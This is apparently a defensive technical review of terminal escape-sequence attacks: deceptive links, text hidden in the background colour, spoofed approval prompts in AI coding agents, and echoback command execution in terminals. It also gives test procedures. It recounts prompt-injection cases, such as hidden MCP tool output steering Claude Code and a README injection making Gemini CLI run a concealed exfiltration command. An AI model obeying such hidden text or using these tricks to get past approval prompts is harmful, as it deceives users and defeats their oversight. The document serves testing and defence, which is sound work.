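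A terminal link has an address and a visible label, and nothing requires them to match. The program sends an opening sequence that contains the address, then the label, then a closing sequence with an empty address. This harmless example uses an email link:

`printf '\033]8;;mailto:b@example.com\033\\a@example.com\033]8;;\033\\\n'`

The window shows the address beginning with "a". In a terminal that supports email links, clicking it starts a message to the address beginning with "b".

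Trail of Bits' version asks the user to log in through a link labelled with a legitimate service's address, but the link opens a phishing site. STÖK's example is an error message with what looks like a link to a Microsoft help page. The link actually points to the Windows command prompt program on the user's own disk. A reviewer should therefore check whether a terminal shows a link's real address and which types of address it will open.

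An attacker can also leave out the sequence that closes a link. The link then continues into whatever the terminal prints next, so a trusted program's output can become clickable and lead to the attacker's site.

The trick fails if the terminal doesn't support these links, because the label is then ordinary text. Some terminals automatically turn any visible web address into a link, and clicking it takes the user to that address. STÖK found that only some of the terminals that support labelled links warn the user. After a click, the browser's address bar shows the real destination, but by then the user has already visited the site.

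An application can avoid the problem by displaying a link's address. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) changed its VS Code extension so that links in Claude's replies to Claude sign-in, connector or API addresses appear as text with the address and do not open in the browser. In the terminal version of Claude Code, users can turn hyperlinks off by setting `FORCE_HYPERLINK` to `false`, although before 30 October 2026 that value turned them on.

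### Text in the background colour

A program can hide text by giving it the same colour as the terminal's background. The terminal still stores and draws the characters, but the reader sees blank space.

Trail of Bits used this method in their April 2025 test of Claude Code 0.2.76. They wrote an MCP tool and used its description to instruct the model to call it first whenever the user asked about programming, security or IT. They presented this as a compliance requirement. When called, the tool returned a dull account of the user's Linux, Windows and macOS computers.

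One sentence in the middle said that the Windows computer had to get its Python packages from a particular server. The escape sequence `[38;5;231;49m` came before that sentence, and `[m`, which restores the normal settings, came after it. The user saw the account of the computers in the window without that sentence.

The model received the sentence and acted on it. In answer to a later question, it suggested downloading packages from the server, which in a real attack would belong to the attacker. Those packages could put malicious code into everything the developer builds. The suggestion was visible, so a suspicious user could have questioned the address, but nothing in the tool output on the screen indicated where the suggestion came from.

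The post reports a single success and gives no success rate. For cursor movement, clearing and links, it gives example strings but no results from Claude Code. The test shows that a model could follow text the user couldn't see, but gives little evidence of how often one would.

The post is wrong to say that the code sets both the text and the background to white. `38;5;231` makes the text white, but `49` selects the terminal's default background, whatever its colour. On a dark background, which many developers use, the sentence meant to be hidden would appear in bright white. Even on a light background, VS Code's terminal can make the sentence visible, because it adjusts low-contrast text colours by default.

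An attacker can set the background by replacing `49` with `48;5;231`. This makes the words unreadable in most terminals, but they appear as a white bar in a dark window. The escape sequence `ESC[8m` conceals text on any background, but only some terminals support it. A reviewer who tests only one colour in one theme can easily mistake an unsafe program for a safe one.

### Whether later versions of Claude Code changed this

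Claude Code had reached version 2.1.305 by October 2026, so a result from version 0.2.76 is weak evidence about the current program. The release notes are inconclusive. Those for versions 2.1.83 to 2.1.114, from March and April 2026, list no change to the filtering of MCP output. An entry of 2 April lists a faster `stripAnsi`, evidently a function that removes escape sequences, so the program was filtering some text by then, but the entry doesn't specify which text.

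Anthropic has fixed related problems in other parts of the program:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 17 April | A command of several lines that begins with a comment now appears in full in the transcript, which closes a way to spoof the display |
| 2 October | A built-in substitute for GitHub's command-line tool stopped sending control characters from file names and error messages to the terminal |
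| 14 October | Claude Code stopped offering skills and commands whose file names contain hidden or direction-changing characters |
| 26 October | JSON output began to spell out some control and invisible characters as `\u` codes |

Anthropic fixed similar faults in approval prompts in July and August, according to Ishikawa's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (2026) and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026). Each fix applies to one place, and none is described as covering the tool output that Trail of Bits used. Anthropic may have closed that route without announcing it, or while fixing something else.

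Developers of other agents have dealt with the problem more explicitly. Bagabas's code change *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool* makes the agent Crush display control characters in tool content as visible text. OSV's *ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection* (2026) records that OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that made it possible to forge text in approval prompts through tool titles.

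A direct test takes a few minutes and gives an answer for the installed version. The tester adds this harmless tool to an MCP server written in Python:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def display_check() -> str:
    """Return a harmless test string."""
    return "\x1b[35mmcp-colour\x1b[0m mcp-one\x1b[7Dmcp-two"
```

The tester then asks the agent to call the tool and looks at the output panel, expanding it if the agent shows only a summary. If `mcp-colour` appears in magenta, colour codes reach the terminal. The escape sequence `ESC[7D` moves the cursor seven columns left, so if `mcp-two` is visible and `mcp-one` is not, cursor movements reach it too.

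The two results can differ because some programs deliberately keep colour codes and remove all other control sequences. This prevents output from overwriting or clearing text on the screen, but instructions can still be hidden in text that matches the background colour.

Finally, the tester asks the model what the tool returned. If the answer includes `mcp-one` but the panel doesn't show it, the tester has reproduced the difference between the text the model receives and the text the user sees.

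A summary view can hide an instruction even when the text contains no control characters. Claude Code's focus view, added in April 2026, reduces each tool call to one line, so the user may never see the text that the model read. Filtering cannot prevent this, so the user has to open the full transcript to see that text.

### Recovering the hidden text

A user who suspects that something is missing can try selecting the text with the mouse or scrolling up. What this reveals depends on the method:

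| Method | Selecting and copying | Scrolling up |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the background colour | copies the hidden words | shows the same blank space |
| Overwriting with cursor movement | copies only the cover text | shows any rows that had left the window before the overwrite |
| Backspace or carriage return | copies only the cover text | shows only the cover text |
| Clearing the screen | copies only what came afterwards | shows the erased rows in some terminals |
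| Link with a false address | copies the visible label | makes no difference |

Copying the address shown in a suspicious link and pasting it into the browser takes the user to that address, which may be safer than clicking the link.

A recording of the raw bytes contains everything, but the user sees it all only if the program used to read it displays escape sequences as text. STÖK shows the same log line in several programs. Vim and nano display the sequences as visible characters, whereas `cat`, `grep`, `tail` and `awk` pass them to the terminal, which carries them out again.

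The agent's own transcript can include text that a terminal recording misses, because a program may hide or shorten text before sending it to the screen. Since 14 October 2026, Claude Code's local transcripts have also recorded the system prompt, tools and parameters of each request to the model. A user can therefore compare a tool's description as the model received it with what appeared in the window.

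## Checking that approval prompts show what will run

Before asking for approval, the agent stores the proposed action as data, such as a command or a file path, and prints a prompt based on it. If the user agrees, the agent acts on the stored data. If the prompt on the screen shows something different, the agent will carry out an action the user did not approve.

An attacker can make an approval prompt differ from the command that will run by using cursor movements to overwrite text. Ordinary code that trims, shortens or tidies text before display can also cause a mismatch.

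### Tool titles in OpenClaw

CVE-2026-35651 affected how OpenClaw asked for permission over the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects agents to the programs that display them. A permission request includes a free-text title for the tool call. For example, OpenClaw's test code uses the title `read: src/index.ts`, with options to allow the call once or reject it.

According to OSV, a tool's title could carry control sequences into approval prompts and permission logs in versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24. Anyone who controlled the tool's metadata could therefore change the text that users relied on when deciding whether to approve. They could also mislead anyone who later read the log.

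OpenClaw already had a filter, `stripAnsi`. Code changes by Koc (2026) show that in early March it removed only colour sequences and clickable links. Cursor movements start with the same two characters as colour codes but end in a different letter, so the filter left them in. This harmless title, in caret notation, shows the effect:

`read: old.txt^[[7Dnew.txt`

The terminal displays `read: new.txt`. The same source file had a stricter function for log messages, which also removed the escape character, but the permission logs evidently did not use that function.

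To fix this, OpenClaw's developers cleaned titles before they reached any prompt or log, and extended the filter to cover all CSI sequences. Both changes were needed because the old filter let cursor movements through and some code never called it. The description of the fix mentions only CSI, so a tester should also try backspaces and OSC sequences.

The text of OSV's advisory gives 2026.3.25 as the first fixed version, as does VulnCheck's *ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in Approval Prompt*, but OSV's package data gives 2026.3.28. Anyone checking an old installation should treat 2026.3.28 as the first fixed version.

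A tool call's title can mislead even without control characters, because it is only a label. A call titled `read: notes.txt` might write to the file. The approval prompt should therefore show the tool's real name and arguments, taken from the call itself.

### A file path that changed when filtered

MITRE's CWE-150 entry, *Improper Neutralization of Escape, Meta, or Control Sequences*, lists a permission dialog that removed escape sequences from the file name it displayed but not from the name the program used. The description matches CVE-2024-27936 in Deno, a program that runs JavaScript and asks the user for permission before a script opens files or starts other programs.

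JuliaLang's *Interactive `run` permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI neutralization* describes how a script could erase lines of Deno's prompt and write its own, making a request to run `cat` look like a request to run `echo`. Deno's developers responded by removing escape sequences from the prompt. This fix led to the flaw, because Deno still granted permission for the original, unfiltered value.

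OSV's *Deno's deno_runtime vulnerable to interactive permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI stripping* (2024) gives an example path, shown here in caret notation:

`/tmp/hello^[[/../../etc/hosts`

The characters from the escape to the first `e` fit the format of a CSI sequence, which allows slashes and dots before the final letter. Removing the sequence leaves `/tmp/hellotc/hosts`, which looks like a temporary file. But file paths have no escape sequences, so `hello^[[` is a directory name, each `..` goes up one level, and the path leads to `/etc/hosts`. When the user approved access to what looked like a temporary file, Deno gave the script access to `/etc/hosts`.

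Deno needed to reject the path, or resolve it and show the result. Printing the path unfiltered would not have helped, because a terminal would normally treat the same characters as an instruction and hide them. Version 1.41.0 fixed the flaw.

### One value for display and execution

What the approval prompt displays and what the program executes must both come from the same checked value. The program should decode the request once, resolve any file paths, and reject or remove characters it does not accept. It should then store the result, build the approval prompt from it, and execute exactly that stored value. If anything changes after the user approves, the program has to ask again.

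In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) calls this property "Consent Integrity" and traces it to a principle for digital signatures, "What You See Is What You Sign". Some hardware wallets apply the principle by sending transaction details from a secure chip directly to their own screen. Weng's prototype computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved action and blocks any other action from running under that approval.

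Weng also requires the prompt to use a channel where the agent can neither display output nor answer the prompt. The prototype assumes such a channel exists but does not implement it. This requirement is hard to meet in a terminal because the agent's output and the prompt usually share one window.

In early 2026, OpenClaw had several flaws that let its approval prompt differ from the command it ran, none of which needed escape sequences. OSV's *system.run approval identity mismatch could execute a different binary than displayed* (2026) describes one in which OpenClaw trimmed spaces from the command it displayed but not from the one it ran. A program whose name ended in a space could therefore run in place of the one shown.

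Another prompt could show `jq --version`, a harmless request for a version number, while OpenClaw ran `./env sh -c 'jq --version'`. `./env` is a file in the current directory that an attacker might have put there. According to OSV's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026), OpenClaw now ties approval to the exact arguments it executes and uses the shorter text only as a preview.

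Settings outside the command, such as environment variables, can also change which program a familiar name starts. OSV's *Windows-compatible env override keys could bypass system.run approval binding* (2026) describes variables that OpenClaw left out of the approval record but applied when it ran the command.

### Long commands and linked files

The security company Tracebit reported a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, two days after Google released it on 25 June 2025. Tracebit hid instructions for the model in a README file, inside the text of a software licence that few developers would read to the end. The instructions made the model request a harmless `grep` search, which many users would allow for the rest of the session. The model then issued a line that began with `grep` but also contained a command to send the user's environment variables to an attacker.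 Gemini CLI treated the whole line as `grep` and ran it without asking.

Gemini CLI still displayed the commands it ran, so the user might have noticed the second command afterwards. Tracebit hid it by putting a long run of spaces before it. If the line also produced some output, the window showed nothing after the spaces. Hiding the command played no part in getting permission for it, because it was already running. Google fixed the flaw in version 0.1.14 on 25 July. When Tracebit repeated the attack on that version, Gemini CLI showed the full command and asked for approval.

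OpenClaw's approval prompt had a similar problem. According to GitLab's *Exec approval display truncation could hide the command being approved* (2026), the prompt shortened very long commands, but OpenClaw ran them in full. An attacker could put harmless text first and the harmful part beyond the cut. SecureLayer7's *openclaw Exec Approval Display Truncation* reports that since version 2026.5.18, OpenClaw has rejected commands that are too long to display. OSV's *Command Truncation in Exec Approval Display* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for the tool-title flaw, so a reviewer who tests only for escape sequences could miss the more serious problem.

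A complete and correctly printed file name can also mislead if it belongs to a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another file. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, tested six coding assistants and found problems with such links in all of them. Several prompts named a settings file in the project when the edit would change a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer wrote the change before the user answered, so the user could only undo it.

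Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the problem. Anthropic initially rejected the report on Claude Code because the user had already agreed to trust the directory and had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information. Wiz has the better argument, since a user can trust a directory without knowing where a link inside it leads.

Anthropic later told Wiz that Claude Code had included a warning about links since version 2.1.32, which is hard to reconcile with Wiz listing version 2.1.42 as affected. Wiz confirms that versions 2.1.173 and later show the warning.

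### Testing a prompt

The reviewer can replace the model with a stub, as in the earlier trace, so that each request contains exactly the intended bytes. A second small program records what the agent actually runs:

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import os, sys
for value in [*sys.argv, os.getcwd()]:
    print(os.fsencode(value).hex(" "))
```

The reviewer saves this as an executable file named `probe` and has the stub request it with a test string as its argument. `probe` prints its own path, its arguments and the working directory in hexadecimal, so its output cannot affect the terminal. If the agent runs commands through a shell, the test string needs single quotes so that the shell doesn't change it.

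| Test string | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| `one^[[3Dtwo`, with a real escape character for `^[` | overwriting by cursor movement |
| `one^H^H^Htwo`, with real backspaces for `^H` | overwriting without an escape sequence |
| `one`, a zero-width space, `two` | invisible characters |
| `one`, 500 spaces, `two` | padding |
| `one`, 20,000 letters, `two` | shortened display |
| a copy of `probe` with a space at the end of its name | trimmed names |
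| a link to a scratch file outside the project | unresolved file paths |

The reviewer should try these in every field that accepts them, including the tool's name and title, each argument, the working directory and any environment variables. A title does not run, so the reviewer should check whether it changes or hides other parts of the prompt.

For each test, the reviewer compares the screen, the permission log and the output of `probe`, and records a failure for any unexplained difference. The log may spell a control character as `\u001b`, so the comparison should use the decoded value. These are the possible results for the first test string:

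| Prompt displays | `probe` receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `two` | `one^[[3Dtwo` | fail: the terminal obeyed the sequence |
| `onetwo` | `one^[[3Dtwo` | fail: the program filtered only the display, as Deno did |
| `onetwo` | `onetwo` | pass: the program filtered the value before using it |
| `one^[[3Dtwo` | `one^[[3Dtwo` | pass: the prompt made the character visible |
| an error | nothing | pass: the program rejected the request |

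OpenClaw's *escape invisible exec approval format chars* includes automated tests of this kind. They submit a file name containing a zero-width space and check that the prompt displays `\u{200B}` in its place while the stored command remains unchanged. They also check the text that OpenClaw sends when it forwards an approval request. This second check is worth copying because a user may approve from a different screen.

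That change leaves a small ambiguity, because a command containing the eight visible characters `\u{200B}` produces the same prompt as one containing the invisible character. A program can avoid this by doubling any backslash already in the command, or by highlighting the replacements it inserted. Caret notation is ambiguous in the same way.

The reviewer should repeat the tests in a narrow window and in each display mode. Finally, to test whether the agent reuses permission, the reviewer should approve a command once, change one character of an argument and submit it again. The agent should ask again unless the user clearly agreed to a broader rule.

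### Users who approve without reading

Accurate prompts do not help a user who approves everything. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, describe "click-fatigue" in the code editor Cursor. When an agent makes many edits, a poisoned tool can add one harmful command to the queue, and a user who skims the list may click "Approve All".

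Prompting more often could make this worse. Weng's prototype prompts the user about any command it cannot recognise as safe, and it marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal command use as impossible to inspect. It also let 10.0% of 1,330 documented abuses of ordinary Unix programs pass without a warning. Trusting more programs would reduce prompts but let more abuses through.

Even a careful reader may not understand an accurate prompt. A prompt can show the complete command `python3 deploy.py` without showing what the script does. Weng's prototype reads such scripts before deciding whether to warn the user, and Weng states that the method guarantees an accurate display, not that the user will understand it.

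Even if few users read approval prompts, accurate prompts make an attack harder to repeat unnoticed. Suppose an attack reaches 100 users and only five read their prompts. All five may approve the command if the prompt is forged, but if it is accurate, each of them could refuse the command and report it, which could protect the other 95.

The checked value is also useful when nobody reads the prompt. The program can apply automatic rules to it, such as refusing to write outside the project, and can log it so that an investigator can later see what ran. The rules also let the program ask the user for approval less often.

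## When the terminal itself types a command

A forged approval prompt works only if the user agrees to it. An echoback flaw can remove the need for that agreement, because the terminal itself types the attacker's text into the shell.

### One harmless reply, step by step

HD Moore's 2003 attack, the earliest known write-up of the method, used the window title. This command goes through the same steps with a harmless word:

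`printf '\033]0;notes\007\033[21t'`

The table shows what happens on a terminal that reports its title, with `^G` for the bell character.

| Step | Bytes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store | `^[]0;notes^G` | the terminal sets the window title to "notes" |
| 2. Query | `^[[21t` | the output asks the terminal for the title |
| 3. Reply | `^[]lnotes^[\` | the terminal writes this to the input side of the pseudoterminal |
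| 4. Read | `^[]lnotes^[\` | `printf` has exited, so the shell reads the reply as typing |
| 5. Enter | none | `lnotes` stays on the command line |

The letter `l` is part of the reply's format. The shell usually discards the escape sequences at both ends as unknown key combinations and keeps the letters between them. If the user presses Enter, the shell reports that it can't find a command called `lnotes`.

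Moore's title contained a command that downloaded and ran a script. It began with a semicolon, which separates commands in a shell, so the shell ran the stray `l` as a separate command, which failed. The output then reset the title, printed a request to press Enter and made any further text invisible, so the user saw the request but not the command.

Users can find it hard to avoid pressing Enter. In one demonstration against xterm, David Leadbeater's output also changed how the terminal sent key presses, so that Ctrl-C no longer cancelled the line. A user who tried one key after another would eventually press Enter. Leadbeater advises closing the window in that situation.

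An echoback flaw is full if the terminal's reply can include control characters such as newline, and limited if it can't. Shells treat a newline like the carriage return from the Enter key, so a full echoback flaw can run a command as soon as the terminal displays the text. A limited flaw needs something else to supply Enter. In Moore's attack the user pressed it, but later researchers found several ways to supply it without the user.

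### Leadbeater's audit

Leadbeater audited terminals in late 2022 and 2023, focusing on open-source ones, and found flaws on all the main desktop systems. The headline count was ten CVEs against terminal emulators. The final list has twelve entries, but one is for the pager `less` and another is for the text console in OpenBSD's kernel, which probably explains the difference.

Eight of the twelve are echoback flaws:

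| What the output queries | Terminal | CVE | Echoback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window title | ConEmu | CVE-2022-46387 | full |
| Window title, after an incomplete fix | ConEmu | CVE-2023-39150 | some control characters |
| Font name | xterm | CVE-2022-45063 | limited |
| Font name | mintty | CVE-2023-39726 | full |
| A setting (DECRQSS) | iTerm2 | CVE-2022-45872 | nearly full |
| A setting (DECRQSS) | mintty | CVE-2022-47583 | full |
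| A setting (DECRQSS) | SwiftTerm | CVE-2022-23465 | full |
| Name of a character set in ReGIS, an old graphics format | xterm | CVE-2023-40359 | control characters included |

Most terminals had turned title reporting off since 2003, but WezTerm, SwiftTerm and ConEmu had it on by default. Moore's original command worked unchanged in WezTerm, although the user still had to press Enter. ConEmu also accepted control characters in the title, so the command ran by itself. ConEmu's first fix blocked only some of these characters. It still allowed Ctrl-O, which makes some command-line editors run the current line and fetch the next one from the history. The second fix stopped commands from running by themselves, but ConEmu kept title reporting, so the 2003 version of the attack still worked.

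The xterm font flaw let even a limited echoback run a command. A program can ask xterm to use a font and later ask which font it uses. If the font didn't exist, xterm kept the old one but still returned the requested name. The name could not contain control characters, but the reply could end with the bell character, which is the same byte as Ctrl-G. In one mode of the Zsh shell, Ctrl-G expands whatever is on the command line, and expansion runs any command written inside `$(...)`, so the command ran without anyone pressing Enter. Debian and Red Hat had turned xterm's font operations off, but xterm's own default left them on.

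DECRQSS is a request for one of the terminal's current settings, such as the text colour. Paul Szabo reported in 2008 that xterm answered an invalid request by returning part of the request itself, including any control characters. Fourteen years later, Leadbeater found versions of the same flaw in iTerm2, mintty, SwiftTerm and Kitty. The flaw in Kitty was limited and received no CVE. iTerm2 allowed a control character only at the end of a request, but an attacker could send several requests in a row.

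The flaw probably came from a mistake in documentation. Leadbeater tested a real VT520, a hardware terminal from the 1990s, and it never returned text from an invalid request. xterm's reference for control sequences incorrectly described terminals as returning that text, and developers of other terminals followed it. xterm's maintainers corrected the reference in 2023. A terminal's age is therefore poor evidence of whether it is safe, since a new program that carefully follows a faulty reference will have the same flaw.

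The audit also covered the programs that print the text. In one demonstration, the attacker put text in a Git commit message, and typing `git log` in mintty was enough to run a command. The attack also relied on a flaw in `less`, which let the attacker's characters through as part of a link. In another demonstration, the attacker put text in the names of running processes, and the user opened the process viewer `top`. One of the terminal's replies contained Ctrl-C, which ended `top`, so the shell read the replies that followed.

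### Ghostty and the vi key bindings

Mitchell Hashimoto released version 1.0 of a new terminal, Ghostty, on 26 December 2024. Leadbeater ran an automatic tester on it and found Moore's title flaw again, which was assigned CVE-2024-56803. The attacker could not use a newline, but Leadbeater (2024) showed in *Déjà vu* that users whose shell had vi key bindings didn't need to press Enter for the command to run.

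These key bindings come from the text editor vi and have two modes. In insert mode, letters appear on the command line, while in normal mode they are editing commands, such as "move right" or "delete". The user presses the escape key to go from insert mode to normal mode, and every title reply starts with the escape character. The reply therefore puts the shell into normal mode before it reads the attacker's text.

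The attack used two titles and queried each one:

| Part of the replies | Effect in Zsh with vi key bindings |
|---|---|
| Escape character at the start of the first reply | switches to normal mode |
| First letter of the first title | switches back to insert mode |
| Rest of the first title | types the attacker's command |
| Escape character at the start of the second reply | switches to normal mode again |
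| Second title | calls, by name, the editing function that Enter normally calls |

Bash has no such named call, so its second title made Bash open the command line in the vi editor and then made vi save and quit, after which Bash runs the saved line. For both shells, the two titles contained only printable bytes, so filtering their contents would have removed nothing.

Bash users have to turn vi key bindings on. In Zsh they may be on without the user's knowledge, because every version up to 5.9 chose them if the `EDITOR` or `VISUAL` environment variable contained the letters "vi", as it did when the default editor was set to `vim`. Zsh's developers had since removed this rule, but had not yet released the change. A user can check with `bindkey -lL main`, whose output includes `viins` if vi key bindings are on.

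An attacker who had taken over a server could also use this flaw against the computer of a user logged in to it. Leadbeater's script paused the user's shell on the server so that it would not read the terminal's replies, printed the sequences and then ended the session. The user's local shell took over the window and read the waiting replies. Ghostty 1.0.1 fixed the flaw by turning title reporting off by default.

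### When a second feature supplies the newline

iTerm2 also had title reporting off until an error turned it back on in versions 3.5.0 and 3.5.1, released on 20 May and 11 June 2024. On 15 June, Leadbeater (2024) called the flaw "not trivially exploitable" because the reply could not contain a newline, but advised users to treat it as a possible way to run commands.

This caution was justified within two days. A researcher called Vin01 had independently found the same error and combined it with iTerm2's support for tmux, a program that runs several terminal sessions in one window. Leadbeater (2024) explained in *iTerm2 3.5.x title reporting bug* that the escape sequence that starts the tmux feature allowed a newline to follow the title. Neither feature could run a command alone, but together they could run one without a key press. iTerm2 3.5.2 turned title reporting off again two days after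 Vin01's report.

The first example of the title query in Vin01's post has `]` where it needs `[`. A terminal that receives this version starts reading an OSC sequence and sends no reply, so even a vulnerable one would seem safe to a tester. The full attack further down the post has the correct character.

Kitty had a flaw of this type in August 2026. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2513692 (CVE-2026-72913)* (2026), one of Kitty's internal functions wrote printable text from the output into the shell's input, and another, part of its SSH feature, added a newline. Version 0.48.2 fixed this. In June, Kitty had fixed a full echoback flaw, in which a query about colours returned the attacker's bytes with newlines intact. OSV's *CVE-2026-54057* (2026) lists 0.47.3 as the first version safe from the June flaw, but users who updated to that version still had the August one.

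These cases show that it is risky to dismiss a limited echoback flaw on the grounds that the user would have to press Enter. That is true only if no other feature that can write to the same input can supply the Enter.

### The forged SSH helper in iTerm2

CVE-2026-41253, the iTerm2 flaw that Calif published in April 2026, arose from SSH integration, a feature for remote sessions. iTerm2 normally starts a helper script on the remote computer. The two have no separate connection, so iTerm2 types its requests into the session and the helper prints its answers as escape sequences. The helper announces itself with a DCS sequence and sends its later output in OSC 135 sequences.

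iTerm2 did not check that a helper existed. A text file could therefore contain the announcement and all the answers in advance, and iTerm2 would produce the requests by itself:

| What the file contains | What iTerm2 then types | What the local shell does |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement, with SSH arguments that the attacker chose | a request for the name of the remote shell | finds no such command |
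| A plausible answer | a request for the Python version | finds no such command |
| An answer that the Python request failed, and a message ending the session | a request to run a command, built from the SSH arguments | rejects every line except the last |

In a real session, `ssh` would have passed these requests on to the remote computer. Here `ssh` wasn't running, so the local shell read them. iTerm2 ends each line of a request itself, which means the attacker did not have to supply Enter.

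iTerm2 encodes its requests in base64, so the attacker could not write a command directly. Base64 uses only letters, digits, `+`, `/` and `=`, so it can't produce a space or an option such as `-a`. But it can produce a slash, and a shell treats a word containing a slash as the path of a program. iTerm2 splits long requests into lines of 128 characters, and Nguyen chose the SSH arguments so that the last line was `ace/c+aliFIo`. If the current directory had a folder `ace` containing an executable file `c+aliFIo`, the shell ran that file.

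Leadbeater had used a similar method in 2023 with replies that the attacker could only partly choose. A terminal may report a colour as `rgb:ffff/0000/0000`, which also contains slashes. The attacker's output first set the colour to red, which made the reply predictable, and then queried the colour. If a file existed at the matching path, the shell ran it when the user pressed Enter.

The attack is more practical than the odd file name makes it look, because an archive or a Git repository can deliver the text file and the executable together. Nguyen's demonstration used a zip file. The attack works only if the user has both files and displays the text from the folder that contains `ace`, which for a README would usually be the project's top folder.

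NVD's *CVE-2026-41253 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, describes it as affecting the display of "a .txt file". The mechanism doesn't depend on the file extension. The same sequences in a server's welcome message could also trigger the flaw if the matching file was already on the user's computer.

### Seventeen days between the fix and the publication

Calif published its account before most users could install the fix.

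| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Calif reports the flaw |
| 31 March | iTerm2's developer adds a fix to the public source code |
| 17 April | Calif publishes the flaw and a working demonstration |
| 18 April | NVD publishes its record, which lists versions up to 3.6.9 as affected |
| 20 April | iTerm2 builds version 3.6.10, the first stable version with the fix |

The last date comes from VPNCentral's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution through SSH integration*. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) ends the affected range slightly earlier, at the first beta of 3.6.10. It also lists versions back to 2011, but that starting point is probably the oldest version in the source code, since SSH integration is much newer.

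A reader of Calif's blog called the timing "hard to defend", because publication made the flaw widely known while users of the stable version had no fix. Calif's researchers had reason to think the flaw was no longer secret, because they had used a language model to rebuild the attack from the public fix alone. Anyone else watching the source code could have done the same from 31 March.

Both points are sound, and they concern different attackers. A capable attacker had 20 days between the public fix and the stable version, regardless of what Calif did. Calif's publication gave everyone else a ready-made attack for the last three of those days. The developer could have avoided most of the exposure by making the fix public and releasing the stable version at the same time.

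### Whether the feature had to be on

Some readers dismissed the flaw because they thought it affected only an optional feature. One argued on the forum Hacker News that Shell Integration was off by default and that nobody who left it off had a problem. If this were right, most iTerm2 users would have been safe.

The argument confuses Shell Integration, a set of scripts that users can add to their shell, with SSH integration, which had the flaw. Another commenter, cryptbe, replied that the feature was "enabled by default" and suggested testing it. The critic then said it seemed to be off on their own computer, but that they might have turned it off themselves.

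Nguyen's instructions support cryptbe. They involve creating the two files, unpacking them and running `cat`, with no change to iTerm2's settings. NVD also lists no setting among the conditions. None was necessary because the forged announcement itself started the feature, whether or not the user had ever used it to connect to a server.

iTerm2 had a similar problem in 2019 with its tmux feature, which let output run commands in versions up to 3.3.5. Oliver (2019), in *iTerm2 with tmux integration is vulnerable to remote command execution*, noted that users could not turn that feature off in the settings at all. A reviewer should therefore ask whether output can start a feature, and not only whether anyone uses it.

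iTerm2's developer objected on other grounds, calling the headline claim overblown because the flaw was only one link in a chain of attack. This is a better objection, since the matching file really does limit the attack. It lasted only until November.

### An image error that kept its newlines

On 21 November 2026, a researcher writing as ii4gsp published another iTerm2 flaw, which needed no matching file. It affected versions 3.6.1 to 3.7.8, so users who had installed 3.6.10 in April were still vulnerable. Version 3.7.9 fixed it. *iTerm2 Arbitrary Command Execution via Kitty Image Protocol APC Response Injection* (ii4gsp, 2026) reports that the attack worked every time with the default settings in bash, Zsh and fish.

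The flaw was in iTerm2's support for the Kitty image protocol, which lets a program show a picture in the terminal. The program can send the picture itself or only the path to an image file. If the terminal can't load the file, it sends back an error message.

The attacker's output includes a request for an image at a path with newlines in it that can't be loaded. macOS produces an error message that contains the path. iTerm2 copied this message into its reply, and the shell treated each newline as Enter. The shell tries to run the text before the path and rejects it, but the first newline ends that text, so the attacker's command can go on its own line.

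Echoback normally needs one sequence to store a value and another to query it, but here a single request does both. The request is invisible in what `cat` displays because the terminal interprets it as an instruction. The protocol encodes the path in base64, which also hides the newlines in the raw bytes. A filter that looks for newlines inside escape sequences would therefore miss the attack, but removing the escape character would stop it.

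ii4gsp identifies three faults that had to occur together. iTerm2 checks whether to trust the source before it acts on OSC sequences, but it had no such check for APC sequences, which the image protocol uses. The error message kept its newlines. And iTerm2 wrote the reply to the shell's input in every case. Removing only the newlines would have stopped the published attack but left a limited echoback flaw, with all the uncertainty that involves.

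This attack should not work when iTerm2's tmux mode is on. In the published code, the function that handles APC sequences returns before it reaches the image code in that mode.

iTerm2's *Stable Releases* lists support for loading images from files as new in version 3.6.1, built on 18 September 2025. This matches the start of the affected range, so the flaw probably arrived with the feature and remained for 14 months. Kitty, where the protocol comes from, had already made almost the same mistake. The Debian security notice *dsa 4819 kitty security update* credits Stephane Chauveau with discovering that Kitty returned an unfiltered file name in an image error, which could run commands when a user displayed a file with `cat`. As with DECRQSS, a second terminal copied a feature and repeated a flaw that the first had fixed.

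### Conditions for each flaw

Every flaw in this table also needs the attacker's control characters to reach the terminal unfiltered. "Nothing" in the last column means that displaying the text is enough.

| Flaw | Vulnerable versions | Terminal setting | Shell mode | Local file | What the user must do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WezTerm, title | before the 2022 fix | default | any | none | press Enter |
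| ConEmu, title (CVE-2022-46387) | before the first fix | default | any | none | nothing |
| xterm, font (CVE-2022-45063) | before patch 375 | font operations on | Zsh with vi key bindings | none | nothing |
| iTerm2, DECRQSS (CVE-2022-45872) | before 3.4.18 | default | any | none | nothing |
| mintty, DECRQSS (CVE-2022-47583) | before 3.6.3 | default | any | none | nothing |
| mintty, font (CVE-2023-39726) | before 3.6.5 | default | any | none | nothing |
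| iTerm2, title and tmux (CVE-2024-38396) | 3.5.0 and 3.5.1 | default | any | none | nothing |
| Ghostty, title (CVE-2024-56803) | 1.0.0 | default | vi key bindings in Zsh or Bash | none | nothing; in other modes, press Enter |
| iTerm2, SSH helper (CVE-2026-41253) | up to 3.6.9 | default | any | executable with the matching name | nothing, if already in the right folder |
| Kitty, colour query (CVE-2026-54057) | before 0.47.3 | none listed | none listed | none listed | nothing |
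| Kitty, two functions (CVE-2026-72913) | before 0.48.2 | none listed | none listed | none listed | nothing |
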